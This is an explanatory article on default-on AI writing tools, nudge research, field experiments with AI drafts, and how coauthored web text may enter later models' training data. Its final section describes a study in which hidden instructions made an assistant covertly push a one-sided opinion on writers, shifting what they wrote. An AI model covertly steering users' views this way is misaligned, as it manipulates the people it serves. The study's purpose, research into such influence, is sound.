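# How Default AI Writing Tools Change Human Text and the Data That Trains Later Models

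## AI coauthorship, default settings and training data

AI writing tools correct, suggest, rewrite or draft text. Recent ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Email services, word processors and publishing platforms now include these tools, often switched on by default.

Some of the resulting text goes onto the public web, where companies collect training data for new language models. A later model can therefore be trained on sentences that an earlier model suggested and a person accepted. How much this matters depends on how often people accept AI help, how much it changes what they write, and whether developers select the resulting text for training. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately.

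### From spelling correction to generated text

People and models can divide the work of writing in many ways. Suppose a resident drafts this complaint for a town's website: "The libary shuts early on Fridays now and I think thats a shame for the kids." The table shows what readers might see as the model does more of the writing.

| Level | What happens | Published sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | The tool fixes two errors. | The library shuts early on Fridays now and I think that's a shame for the kids. |
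| Accepted phrase | The resident pauses after "I think that's" and accepts the ending that appears at the cursor. | The library shuts early on Fridays now and I think that's a real loss for the community. |
| AI rewrite | The resident types the whole sentence and asks the tool to make it formal. | The library's reduced Friday hours are a regrettable change for local children. |
| AI first draft with human edits | The resident asks for a post about the library's hours, cuts the model's sentence in half and adds the last two words. | The library's decision to close early on Fridays is a setback for families, mine included. |
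| Fully generated text | The resident asks for a post and publishes it unchanged. | Access to a public library is vital to a thriving community, and shorter Friday hours put it at risk. |

AI coauthorship is writing in which a person and a model each supply part of the wording or ideas. It includes accepted phrase suggestions, rewrites and edited drafts. It excludes spelling corrections, which add neither wording nor ideas, and fully generated posts, for which the person supplies only the request.

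The amount of AI wording in a text is a poor guide to how much its meaning has changed. The accepted phrase is six words long, but it removes any mention of the children from the complaint. The rewrite changes nearly all the wording and still mentions the children, though it drops "I think", which makes an opinion read more like a finding.

Products also blur the line between proofreading and rewriting. Google's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026) describes a proofreading feature that covers word choice and sentence structure as well as spelling and grammar, so someone who presses "Proofread" may get something close to a rewrite.

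Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale can capture these differences. The proposal gives a passage separate ratings for how it originated, how later editing changed it and how thoroughly anyone reviewed it. Optional ratings cover the purpose of the AI use, who directed the work and whether a record survives. Xexéo rated the article itself as text that a model generated through a long conversation, with AI help on the concepts and a full human review. The label "AI-generated" would be accurate for that article but would omit the review. Xexéo grants that authors may not be able to tell neighbouring levels apart reliably, which would make the ratings look more exact than they are.

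### Three design choices behind the word "default"

A default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. People discussing writing tools use the word for at least three design choices, which developers can make independently of one another.

The most familiar default setting is whether the feature is on. An opt-in feature is off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out feature is on until the user turns it off. In a workplace, an administrator may choose the setting before the user does. Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026), for instance, describes drafting options available by default once certain Gemini settings are enabled.

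Some AI writing features act only on request, even when they are turned on. Gmail's drafting tool, for example, revises nothing until the user types an instruction. Other tools offer text without being asked. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) calls an assistant proactive if it infers what the user needs and makes suggestions without an explicit prompt. The most common form of proactive help is the inline suggestion, text that appears at the cursor and that the writer can accept with a key press. In an experiment reported in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), these suggestions appeared whenever a participant paused typing, typically for two seconds.

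*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) argues for AI writing tools that wait until the writer asks for help. Unrequested suggestions can break a writer's concentration and make AI help feel imposed, whereas a button lets the writer decide when to use the tool. The paper acknowledges that people forget the button exists and miss help they would have liked. It also says that proactive help may suit accessibility support or heavy boilerplate, if users can easily turn it off.

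A writing tool can open on a blank page or on a finished AI draft, so that the writer starts by editing or deleting it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied an option between these two at a hospital in the Netherlands. Clinicians saw a patient's question beside an AI draft and had to choose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. This forced choice is one kind of prompt to use AI, a term that also covers buttons and messages inviting the user to write with a model.

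Evidence about one of these choices does not apply to the others. An inline tool can be on and suggest text unprompted on a blank page, while a drafting button can be on and produce nothing until someone clicks it. Making every AI feature opt-in would change nothing for people who then switched the feature on and got a ready-made draft each time they pressed "Reply".

### How web text becomes part of a language model

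The first stage in building a language model is collecting text, most of which usually comes from the web. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and save copies. Some companies run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a small model built so that outsiders can audit its training. Web text makes up roughly 80% of that model's training mix, which contains about 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

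Raw web text is full of menus, advertisements and copies of the same page. Developers strip out the clutter, delete duplicates and score the remaining text for quality, often with a smaller model trained for the job. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that duplicates are a problem because they lead a model trained on the text to memorise redundant passages.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the entire recipe for a family of models from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. The team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion, favoring higher-quality text. In the paper's example, the bottom 40% of the material by quality is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. Two pages that look equally prominent to a reader can therefore carry very different weight in training.

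The next stage is pretraining. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts and habits of phrasing. The Olmo team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then continued on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and question answering.

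A pretrained model is good at continuing a text but unreliable as an assistant. Post-training, a later stage, shapes how it behaves. The Olmo team first trained their model to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewarded good answers, including ones that a program could check. Other developers also work from written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training meant to produce an assistant that fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Because post-training comes after pretraining, it can strengthen or suppress habits the model learned from the web.

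The delay between publication and training can be short. Anthropic dates that system card September 1, 2026, and gives the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training information largely ends, as June 2026. A page posted that spring could have helped train a model released before autumn. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from another developer, reports using Common Crawl data up to October 2025 for a model described in April 2026. These dates show that recent pages were eligible for training, but not whether a particular post was included.

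Anthropic's crawler does not enter pages that require a password, so it does not collect emails drafted with AI unless someone republishes them. However, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats from users who allow their use in training, alongside Common Crawl, the company's own crawl and licensed data.

The same summary lists synthetic data, which is text that developers deliberately generate with models for training. Sources that the Olmo team labels synthetic make up more than half of the 100 billion tokens it added after pretraining. Model output therefore reaches later models both through synthetic data and through text that people write with AI tools. Developers know where the synthetic data they add came from and can test its effect, but coauthored web pages are usually unlabeled.

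### The five links

The argument that default writing tools end up changing later models has five links:

1. Offer: a platform puts an AI writing tool in front of people, by a default setting or by a prompt to use AI.
2. Use: some of those people write with it who would otherwise have written alone.
3. Change in the text: what they write differs in wording, style or content from what they would have produced themselves.
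4. Publication and selection for training: the text appears where a crawler can reach it, and it survives filtering.
5. Effect on the model: a model trained on that text behaves differently from one trained without it.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes a loop in which models draft and suggest text, people choose what to publish, automated systems rank and filter it, and new models learn from a record that earlier models have already altered. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for values. It proposes that models absorb people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in conversation and then absorb them again, until a population settles on views that may be false. Both papers give reasons to expect a loop, but neither follows a set of coauthored texts from the writing tool into a trained model, and the size of the effect depends on every step in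 between.

At the Dutch hospital, clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024 and started 529 of them, or 58%, from the AI draft. By the researchers' word-matching measure, only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft. Some of the clinicians who kept almost nothing may have opened the draft by mistake. Reporting that "58% used AI" would therefore be accurate about how the replies were started but misleading about the words patients read. The replies were private messages that never reached the open web, so they did not add to the public text used for training.

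If any link is false, the conclusion is weaker, but the part affected depends on the link. If default settings don't raise use, the case against the defaults fails, but the web may still fill with AI text because anyone can paste it in from a chatbot. If filters remove most coauthored pages from training data, only the claim about later models is weakened, and the tools may still have changed what people write and read. A link can also hold only weakly. For example, a tool that changes every text by a trivial amount satisfies the third link but gives a later model very little to learn from.

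### Three ways to count the human share

The human share of a body of text is the part that people wrote themselves, and its size depends on whether it is measured in pages or words. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about a quarter of crawlable pages contained AI text in August 2026, counting every page whose text a model generated or edited. The share of words that models wrote may be different.

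Suppose that in a set of 100 pages of 500 words each, people wrote 75 pages without AI, a model changed one word in ten on another 20, and a model generated the last 5 in full. The human share is 75% by pages. The model supplied 50 words on each edited page and 500 on each generated one, or 3,500 of the 50,000 words, so the human share is 93% by words. If the 5 generated pages had 4,000 words each, the human share would still be 75% by pages but would drop to about 69% by words, so either measure can give the lower figure.

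Counting words also requires deciding how much to count an edited word. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates the scope of AI editing, Q, which is the proportion of words affected, from its intensity, M, which is the average size of the change to those words. The overall measure is their product, S = Q × M. A text in which a model lightly adjusted 80% of the words, at an intensity of 0.25, scores 0.2. So does a text in which the model inserted 20% of the words from scratch, at the maximum intensity of 1. A single score or label for the whole text can't distinguish these cases, so Bao and colleagues trained a detector to judge each word. It scores a random edited word higher than a random untouched one about 88% of the time, which is accurate enough for studying patterns but not for determining who wrote a given phrase.

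Ideas are even harder to count. Suppose the people who wrote 15 of the 75 human pages asked a chatbot what to argue and then wrote every sentence themselves. The counts by pages and by words would not change. This case is realistic. Across 1,291 writing sessions, Bhat and colleagues found that seeing AI suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after they accounted for the text that writers had accepted directly. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that models already shape what people do before anyone records the result as "human" data. To count the human share by ideas, a researcher would have to know what each author would have written without the model, which a published page doesn't show.

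## How defaults and prompts raise the use of AI writing tools

Companies can encourage people to use an AI writing tool by turning it on by default or by prompting them to write with it. Psychologists and economists have studied defaults for decades and still disagree about how strong their effects are. The research on AI writing tools is newer and mostly tests what happens when a platform offers people a tool they didn't have before, rather than the effect of defaults.

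### Why people keep the default

The simplest explanation for why people keep defaults is effort. Users have to know that a setting exists and take the time to change it. A default can also imply a recommendation. People assume that whoever chose it had a reason, and an employee who finds a drafting tool already on may conclude that the employer approves of it. A third explanation is that the default becomes the reference point. People who already have a feature tend to think about what they would lose by turning it off, and losses usually weigh more heavily than the possible gains considered by people who have never had it.

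A meta-analysis of 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total, found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This means that the groups with and without the default differed by 0.68 standard deviations, so the average person in the group with the default scored higher than about three-quarters of the group without it. Most studies found that people chose an option more often when it was the default, but several found no significant effect, and two found that people chose it less often. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions than on environmental ones, and larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

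Settings in email and word processors look like a favorable case for defaults on both counts, because they are consumer choices and many people regard them as simply the way the program works. But writing tools differ from most of the classic examples because users still have to act. When an employer enrols workers in a pension plan by default, they save money every month without doing anything, whereas a drafting tool that is turned on by default produces no text until someone uses it.

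A default can greatly change how many people have a feature turned on while changing little of the text they write. Suppose 10% of users would turn a feature on if it started off, 20% would turn it off if it started on, and the other 70% would keep the default either way. The default then determines whether the feature is on for that 70%. But if they accept AI wording in one message out of twenty, and all users write equally often, turning the feature on by default adds AI wording to only 3.5% of messages.

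This calculation would give a different result for a tool that opens with a finished draft, because the AI wording then stays unless the writer removes it. Effort also matters more in that case, since keeping the draft saves the work of writing a letter, which is more than the form a person avoids by keeping a pension default. Writers may even treat a short suggestion at the cursor as a small default, though that question is more about how people compose sentences than about settings.

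### The dispute over nudge research

Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none, so the average published effect may be too high. The debate over this problem is about nudges in general. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them, and defaults are one kind.

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges and found an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many weak or negative results went unpublished, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and also found an average close to zero.

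These averages cover reminders, labels and many other techniques besides defaults. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information and for nudges that help people follow through on intentions. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The data fitted an effect and no effect about equally well. When the team kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the data favored an effect by about three to one. The paper's title is therefore much stronger than its result for this category.

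Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* disputes the corrections because their statistical models assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centered near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little, while a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The published data alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Even in the model that Maier and colleagues used, the true effects vary considerably between nudges, and those above zero average 0.26.

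*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by the economists DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained the full record of 126 randomised trials by two organisations that run nudges for public bodies. The trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant but smaller than the 8.7-point average in trials published in academic journals. For defaults specifically, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of d = 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

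The practical difference between these estimates is large. The table applies them to a feature that 20% of people would choose if it were off by default. It uses a standard conversion, ln(OR) = πd/√3, where d is the estimated effect size and OR is the odds of choosing the feature when it is on by default divided by the odds when it is off.

| Estimate | d | Share who would have the feature if it started on |
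|---|---|---|
| Pooled average of the 58 default studies | 0.68 | 46% |
| Defaults in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* | 0.58 | 42% |
| Structural nudges in Maier and colleagues, most precise results only | 0.23 | 28% |
| Structural nudges in Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.12 | 24% |

A default could therefore add a few percentage points to the share or more than double it. None of these estimates comes from AI writing tools, and the conversion counts everyone who has the feature, whether or not they write with it.

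### What Google and Microsoft currently do

Google (2026) announced on November 10 that "Help me write" in Gmail would be on by default for adult users of Workspace, its package of email and office software for businesses, schools and individuals. The tool drafts a complete email from a short instruction or revises text the user has written. It had previously come with personal accounts and certain Workspace editions. Administrators can turn off Gemini features in Gmail for their organisation, and users can turn them off for themselves.

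The version of Help Me Write that Google is extending to everyone is not personalised. Another version imitates the tone of the user's earlier emails and uses facts from their inbox and stored files. According to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), that version comes with certain business, education and consumer plans. Many people who gain the tool by default will therefore get drafts with nothing of their own style unless they add it themselves.

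Whether "Help me write" is on by default also depends on where an organisation is based. The tool works only for people who have Gmail's smart features enabled, a broader setting that lets Google use the contents of their messages for various automatic functions. According to a Google administrator page, this setting is off by default for organisations based in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on by default everywhere else. Administrators can choose a different default for their staff, who can override it.

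On a help page, Google cites consent as the legal basis for using people's content in this way in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The regional difference therefore reflects data protection rather than concern about writing. It still leaves two large groups using the same product with opposite defaults. Comparing them would be informative, but it would not isolate the default's effect, because the groups also differ in language, law and attitudes to AI. Google's pages include no usage figures for either group.

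Gmail users who turn off the broader setting also lose the automatic sorting of mail into tabs such as "Social" and "Promotions", along with the cards that track parcels and travel bookings. The same setting covers Smart Compose, Gmail's inline suggestion feature. Some features have separate switches that let users avoid this loss, but a user who finds only the general switch has to decide whether getting rid of AI suggestions is worth a messier inbox. This is a concrete example of the reference-point explanation, since the user would be giving up features that already work.

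Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* (2026) reports that Microsoft is turning a different feature, text predictions, off by default in Word for Windows and the web, the older "classic" Outlook for Windows, and Outlook for Mac. Text predictions are Microsoft's version of inline suggestions. Microsoft made the same change on July 1, 2025 in the newer Outlook for Windows, Outlook on the web and the mobile app.

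Microsoft said it changed the default because customer feedback showed that people generally prefer to type their own text. The company gave no numbers, so its statement is weak evidence of how many people felt that way, but it does suggest that the old default kept the feature on for some people who didn't want it. Office Watch complains that the feature had no off switch when Microsoft first released it, and that the switch was later in a different place in each program. The effort of turning the feature off could by itself explain much of why people left it on.

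The announcement is also unclear about whether the new default applies to existing users. Office Watch expects it to apply only to new installations, because it doubts that Microsoft would switch the feature off for people who already have it. If Office Watch is right, millions of people who never opened the settings menu may see predictions for as long as they keep their current installation.

Google's and Microsoft's changes conflict less than they seem to, because the features work differently. Gmail's drafting tool acts only on request, so turning it on mostly gives people the option of using it, whereas turning on text predictions can affect every sentence. Counting the AI features that are on by default would give both the same weight.

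### An experiment with AI-written job posts

The best evidence on what happens when a platform prompts people to write with AI comes from an experiment on a large online labor market where employers hire freelancers. The platform randomly offered some new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, analysed the results for 181,962 employers who joined the experiment between June 7 and July 20, 2023.

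Employers in the control group typed a job description in the usual way. Those in the treatment group first had to choose between two buttons, "get started using AI" and "I'll do it without AI". Those who chose AI described the job in a sentence or two, and a language model turned this into a full post with a list of required skills. A message encouraged them to review the post and "make it your own". They could also use five buttons to make the draft more casual, more formal, shorter or more detailed, or to rewrite it.

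In one case, an employer asked for someone to build an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business publications. The AI draft restated the request more formally and added that the ideal candidate should have research skills, attention to detail and time management skills, none of which the employer had mentioned. These are reasonable to want in a freelancer, but they would fit almost any job on the site.

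About 75% chose the AI draft, though Wiles and Horton describe this figure as a share of employers in one place and of job posts in another. The difference could matter because employers with a draft were more likely to finish a post. Even so, take-up was high, and above the 58% at the Dutch hospital, where clinicians faced a similar forced choice.

Wiles and Horton tested whether text from the AI drafts remained in the published posts. To measure how similar a post would be to an AI draft the employer had never seen, they also had the model write drafts for the control group and kept them hidden. They compared each published post with its draft using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of elements two texts share, divided by the total number of elements in both. It ranges from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. Two posts of 100 elements each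 that share 65 would score 0.65.

The average score was 0.65 in the treatment group and 0.30 in the control group. Employers who rejected the AI also scored about 0.30. Those who accepted it scored 0.89, so most of them changed its draft very little. *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, an MIT Sloan article about a later version of the research, reports that most employers who chose the AI accepted its draft without edits.

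The similarity figures have two problems. The hidden drafts came from a different prompt, which used the job title, skills and expected duration because control employers had never written the short description. A draft based on such a description would probably have resembled their posts more closely, so the 0.30 baseline may be too low. The averages are also not quite consistent. If 75% of posts scored 0.89 and the rest scored 0.30, the treatment group's average would be about 0.74. An average of 0.65 implies that only about 59% of the posts started from AI. The figures may come from different sets of posts. Neither problem overturns the main finding that posts that began as AI drafts stayed close to them.

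Employers rarely used the editing buttons. They used "Make it casual" most often, in 3.3% of cases, followed by "Add more details" in 2% and the other three in between 1% and 2% each. Offering these buttons therefore did little to make employers personalise their drafts, at least when the unedited draft was already good enough to post.

The main results were as follows.

| Outcome | Not offered AI | Offered AI |
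|---|---|---|
| Employers who published a post | 25% | 30% |
| Average time spent on a published post | 8.1 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Average length | 99 words | 100 words |
| Median length | 56 words | 88 words |
| Average applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Posts that led to a hire | 19% | 16% |
| Employers who made a hire | 5% | 5% |

These comparisons include everyone in each group, whether or not they accepted the offer. That is the right comparison for a platform deciding whether to offer the tool, but it understates the effect on the people who used it. The average lengths were nearly identical, but posts that would have been very short became longer and posts that would have been very long became shorter, which is why the median rose so sharply.

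The posts also became more generic. Wiles and Horton converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how close it was to all the others. Average similarity rose from 0.753 to 0.767, which is about a tenth of the gap between the least and the most typical post. The range is narrow because all of the texts are job posts, and even the most unusual one scored 0.67.

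### More text as well as more AI text

In this experiment, the AI tool increased the number of documents people wrote, as well as supplying some of the words. Most first-time employers who begin a post on the platform never finish it, and the AI draft helped some of them finish. Many discussions of AI writing assume instead that people would have written roughly the same documents without a model.

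Based on the published figures, about 248 of every 1,000 employers without the offer published a post, for a total of around 24,000 words. With the offer, about 304 of every 1,000 did so, for a total of around 31,000 words. If 75% of those 304 posts started from AI, then 228 were AI-started, and the number written without the tool fell from 248 to 76 while the total rose by 56. With the lower take-up of 59% that the similarity scores imply, the number written without the tool would still fall by half, to 124.

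Under the first assumption, therefore, roughly three-quarters of the AI-started posts replaced posts that people would otherwise have written, and the other quarter were additional. Both replacement and addition lower the human share, but only replacement reduces the amount of human writing. Asking employers how they wrote their last post would not show this difference. The estimate assumes that control employers wrote without AI, but ChatGPT was already available in 2023, and some may have pasted text from it.

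The extra posts were of little use to jobseekers. Employers with the offer published more posts and received 106,565 more applications, but as a group they hired no more often. The revised paper, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), attributes the extra posts to employers who were less intent on hiring and describes the AI-assisted posts as less informative. It estimates that posting rose 19% and writing time fell 44%, compared with 20% and 40% in the 2024 summary. MIT Sloan reports that a post's chance of leading to a hire fell 15%, revised from an earlier figure of 18%. By the 2025 estimate, the cost to jobseekers was six times the value of the time employers saved.

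The effect on posting was larger among employers who registered from outside the main English-speaking countries, at 6.5 percentage points versus 4.4 for the rest. This fits the effort explanation, because writing a job post in a second language takes more work. It also suggests that such a tool changes who writes in public as well as how they write.

These employers were newcomers filling out an unfamiliar form, which is close to the ideal situation for an AI draft. Among employers who had posted before, 92% of those who started a post published it without help, so the tool could not have raised that share by much. More importantly for the argument about defaults, neither button was preselected, and the control group had no AI tool on the page. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of providing a tool and pushing people to decide whether to use it. It cannot show how that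 effect differs from the effect of a drafting button in a menu or a form that already contains an AI draft.

### One-click cover letters on Freelancer.com

The employers in that experiment were given the choice while posting their first job. People who write the same kind of text every day show a different pattern. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a tool on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for short jobs by submitting a price and a cover letter. On April 19, 2023, the site added a button that generates a letter tailored to the job description, which workers could edit or send immediately. The site gave no advance notice and limited the tool to its more expensive membership plans, which accounted for about 85% of applications in the sample.

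The data covered about 5.5 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. The site recorded every click on the button, so Cui and colleagues did not need surveys or AI detectors. Of the workers with access, 62% used the tool at least once. It contributed to about 19% of the applications that those workers could have written with it, and 17% of all applications.

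The gap between 62% and 17% comes largely from how unevenly people used the tool. Among workers who tried it, about 39% used it for fewer than a tenth of their applications, while more than 17% used it for over nine-tenths. A company that counts everyone who has ever clicked a button will report a high figure even if most of them clicked only once. The lower figure, 17%, is much more useful for studying the composition of text.

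Cui and colleagues also estimated how much the tool changed the letters, measured by the overlap in distinctive words between a letter and the job description. Access to the tool raised this overlap by 0.16 standard deviations on average, while using it raised the overlap by 1.36. The effect of access was only about an eighth as large because people with access still wrote most of their letters without the tool. Any estimate of how a default changes text must similarly account for text written without the tool.

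Workers who used the tool submitted more than 75% of their AI-assisted applications within a minute of clicking the button, and only about 5% after five minutes or more. Elapsed time is an indirect measure of editing, since someone may spend several minutes reading and change nothing, but less than a minute leaves little time to rewrite a letter. Workers whose earlier letters were better tailored tended to spend longer on the AI drafts.

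An additional 3.5 minutes of editing was also associated with a 0.31 percentage point higher chance of winning a job. The average chance was about 0.6%. Cui and colleagues caution that workers may take more care over jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

On both labor platforms, people who started from an AI draft mostly kept it, but the Dutch clinicians often discarded nearly all of the draft they had opened. The stakes of each text may matter more than the design of the button, since a clinician is responsible for the advice in a message to a particular patient, while a freelancer may send dozens of applications knowing that most will fail. No study has compared these settings directly.

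The freelancers could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which came out a month before the tool and could write a comparable letter. But it cost $20 a month, and workers had to copy the job description into a separate window. Cui and colleagues attribute the built-in tool's popularity partly to these differences in cost and convenience. Some of the letters recorded as written without the site's tool probably contained AI text from elsewhere, so 17% is a minimum for overall AI use. Removing a built-in tool would not remove all the AI writing it had produced, since some people would go back to copying and pasting.

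Each membership plan limited how many applications a worker could submit in a month, so the tool had less room to increase the total volume of text than the job-post tool did. Where a platform sets such a limit, making writing easier changes how people write each text before it changes how many they write.

### Access without use

People don't always adopt a tool they are given, even when their employer pays for it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a randomised trial of Microsoft's office assistant with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Nearly 40% of the workers given access used it regularly. Those who used it completed documents 12% faster, so a lack of value doesn't fully explain the low take-up. The assistant can also summarise email, so the regular users include people who used it mostly for reading.

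How AI text is received also affects how much people use it. *Nonslop* (2026) describes a small online game that suggests the next word as players write but penalises them for accepting it. The 74 players made 214 submissions, and in nearly three-quarters of these they accepted no suggestions. They were more likely to accept suggestions when the task was to explain something than when it was to invent or describe something. The game is a poor model of an office, where managers may encourage AI use, but the result does show that people can fairly easily ignore suggestions at the cursor when they have a reason to.

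These figures are difficult to compare. The 40% refers to regular users of a whole office assistant, the 62% to people who tried a letter-writing button once, and the 75% to answers to a forced choice. The same product can look like a success or a disappointment depending on how strictly use is defined. A prompt at the start of a task also reaches people when help is most attractive, whereas an office assistant has to become part of someone's routine.

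### Trials of prompts and the missing trial of defaults

One registered trial was designed to separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of having the tool. In *Measuring AI Adoption Across Randomized Nudges*, Ahmad, Fourney and Horvitz (2024) planned to test messages for Coach, an AI feature that comments on the tone and clarity of an email as someone writes it. All participants would have Coach. One group would see no message about it, and six groups would each see a different invitation to try it.

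The invitations differ in ways that could help explain why prompts work. Unlike the original, one mentions AI explicitly. Some offer tips for the writer to apply, and others offer to rewrite the whole email. Two versions say that personalised tips or a finished rewrite are already "waiting for you", which makes ignoring the tool feel more like giving something up. The main outcome is whether people try Coach. The researchers also planned to record whether those who do then press the button that applies its suggestions, which would distinguish people who use the suggestions from those who are only curious.

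About 1 million business users and 17 million consumers were eligible for the trial, although the program would show a message only when someone's email met certain conditions. The messages were scheduled to run from October 2024 to February 2025. The registry entry, last updated in January 2025, lists no results. The trial shows that a company can run this kind of experiment on its own email product, but until results appear, it provides no evidence about whether the messages worked.

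Other trials also vary whether people are offered AI text. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed AI-generated comments to randomly chosen authors of scientific manuscripts and tracked whether they adopted AI in their own writing over the next year. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 11 teaching assistants saw AI drafts of feedback beside some of the student work they had just graded. Both experiments showed people AI text they hadn't requested, which is closer to a default draft than a menu button is, but neither changed a default setting.

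No published trial appears to randomise whether an AI writing tool is on or off by default. The case that defaults raise AI use therefore rests on general research on defaults, whose strength is disputed, and on experiments showing that many people accept AI drafts when a platform offers them. The case is plausible, and the Wiles and Horton experiment makes it hard to argue that design has no influence on use. But the 75% from that experiment does not estimate the effect of turning a tool on by default. It could be too high for a tool that writers must open from a toolbar, or too low for one that fills the page before they type.

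The missing experiment would be straightforward for a company with millions of new accounts a year. It could randomly start half of them with inline suggestions on and half with suggestions off, keeping the location of the switch and all other features the same. After six months it would measure how many people had changed the setting, what share of messages contained accepted AI text, how many of the suggested words remained in the final version, and how much each group had written in total. The first measure would show how strongly the default affects whether people keep suggestions on, and the other three would show how much it changes what they write.

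Microsoft changed the default at different times in its two versions of Outlook, which offers a weaker substitute for a randomized experiment. For over a year, text predictions were off by default in the newer Outlook and on by default in the classic version. The two programs attract different users, so simply comparing their usage would be misleading. Microsoft could compare accounts created in the same program shortly before and shortly after each change. This would be close to random assignment if nothing else about the program changed that week.

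## How suggestions change a text while it is being written

The effect of inline suggestions depends on what happens in the seconds after a writer stops typing. Most of the detailed evidence about those seconds comes from one experimental platform, which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* to test whether an assistant with a built-in opinion could change what people write and think.

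Participants saw a page that looked like a Reddit discussion and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. When someone stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the editor requested a continuation from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The suggestion appeared in grey at the cursor less than a second later, letter by letter. Participants could accept it one word at a time with the Tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

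The researchers used hidden instructions to make the assistant one-sided. The software inserted a request to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society before each participant's text. When people argued strongly for the other side, the model continued their argument instead, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the latest sentence.

### One writer's paragraph

Bhat and colleagues later gave 19 people the same task on this platform. Right after each session, they replayed it to the writer and paused at the suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. One participant, P7, had an assistant that favored social media. P7 planned to write about finding people with the same particular interests, for philosophical debates or advice about hobbies. As P7 began typing, the tool offered whole sentences that roughly matched this plan. P7 accepted some of them because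 they didn't contradict the plan, even though P7 wouldn't have written them.

P7 then deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. P7 meant to qualify the claim, but a reader could easily take the shorter sentence as a stronger one. P7 also found the accepted sentences generic, so they added an explanation, based on personal experience, of how social media connects people. P7 wrote that explanation without the assistant, but it supported a claim the model had suggested. When asked whether the assistant had influenced them, P7 said it had not, because they had rejected some of its suggestions.

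Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. In the usual psychological account, a writer searches memory for something to say and then puts it into words. A reactive writer reads a proposed sentence, decides whether to agree with it, and only then looks for experiences that fit. The writer still thinks and makes choices, but the choices are among ideas the model suggested.

### Why people press Tab

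The interviews revealed four main reasons for accepting a suggestion:

- Agreement. Most participants accepted sentences that matched their views, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict them.
- Admiration for the prose. One participant took the polished wording as a sign that whoever wrote it had researched the subject.
- Effort. Judging a finished sentence is easier than composing one.
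- Treating the suggestion as a starting point. One participant described suggestions as "more like a default", to be kept unless there was a reason to change them.

On this platform, a suggestion disappeared if the writer kept typing, so it was not strictly a default. Some writers treated it as one anyway, which lowered their standard from writing what they thought to accepting anything they didn't object to.

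Some participants' standard for accepting suggestions fell further during the session. Two read the early suggestions in full, came to trust them, and began pressing Tab before reading to the end of the sentence. A trained writer found the interruptions so irritating that they typed fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Participants also rejected suggestions that they disagreed with, that didn't sound like them, or that seemed unoriginal.

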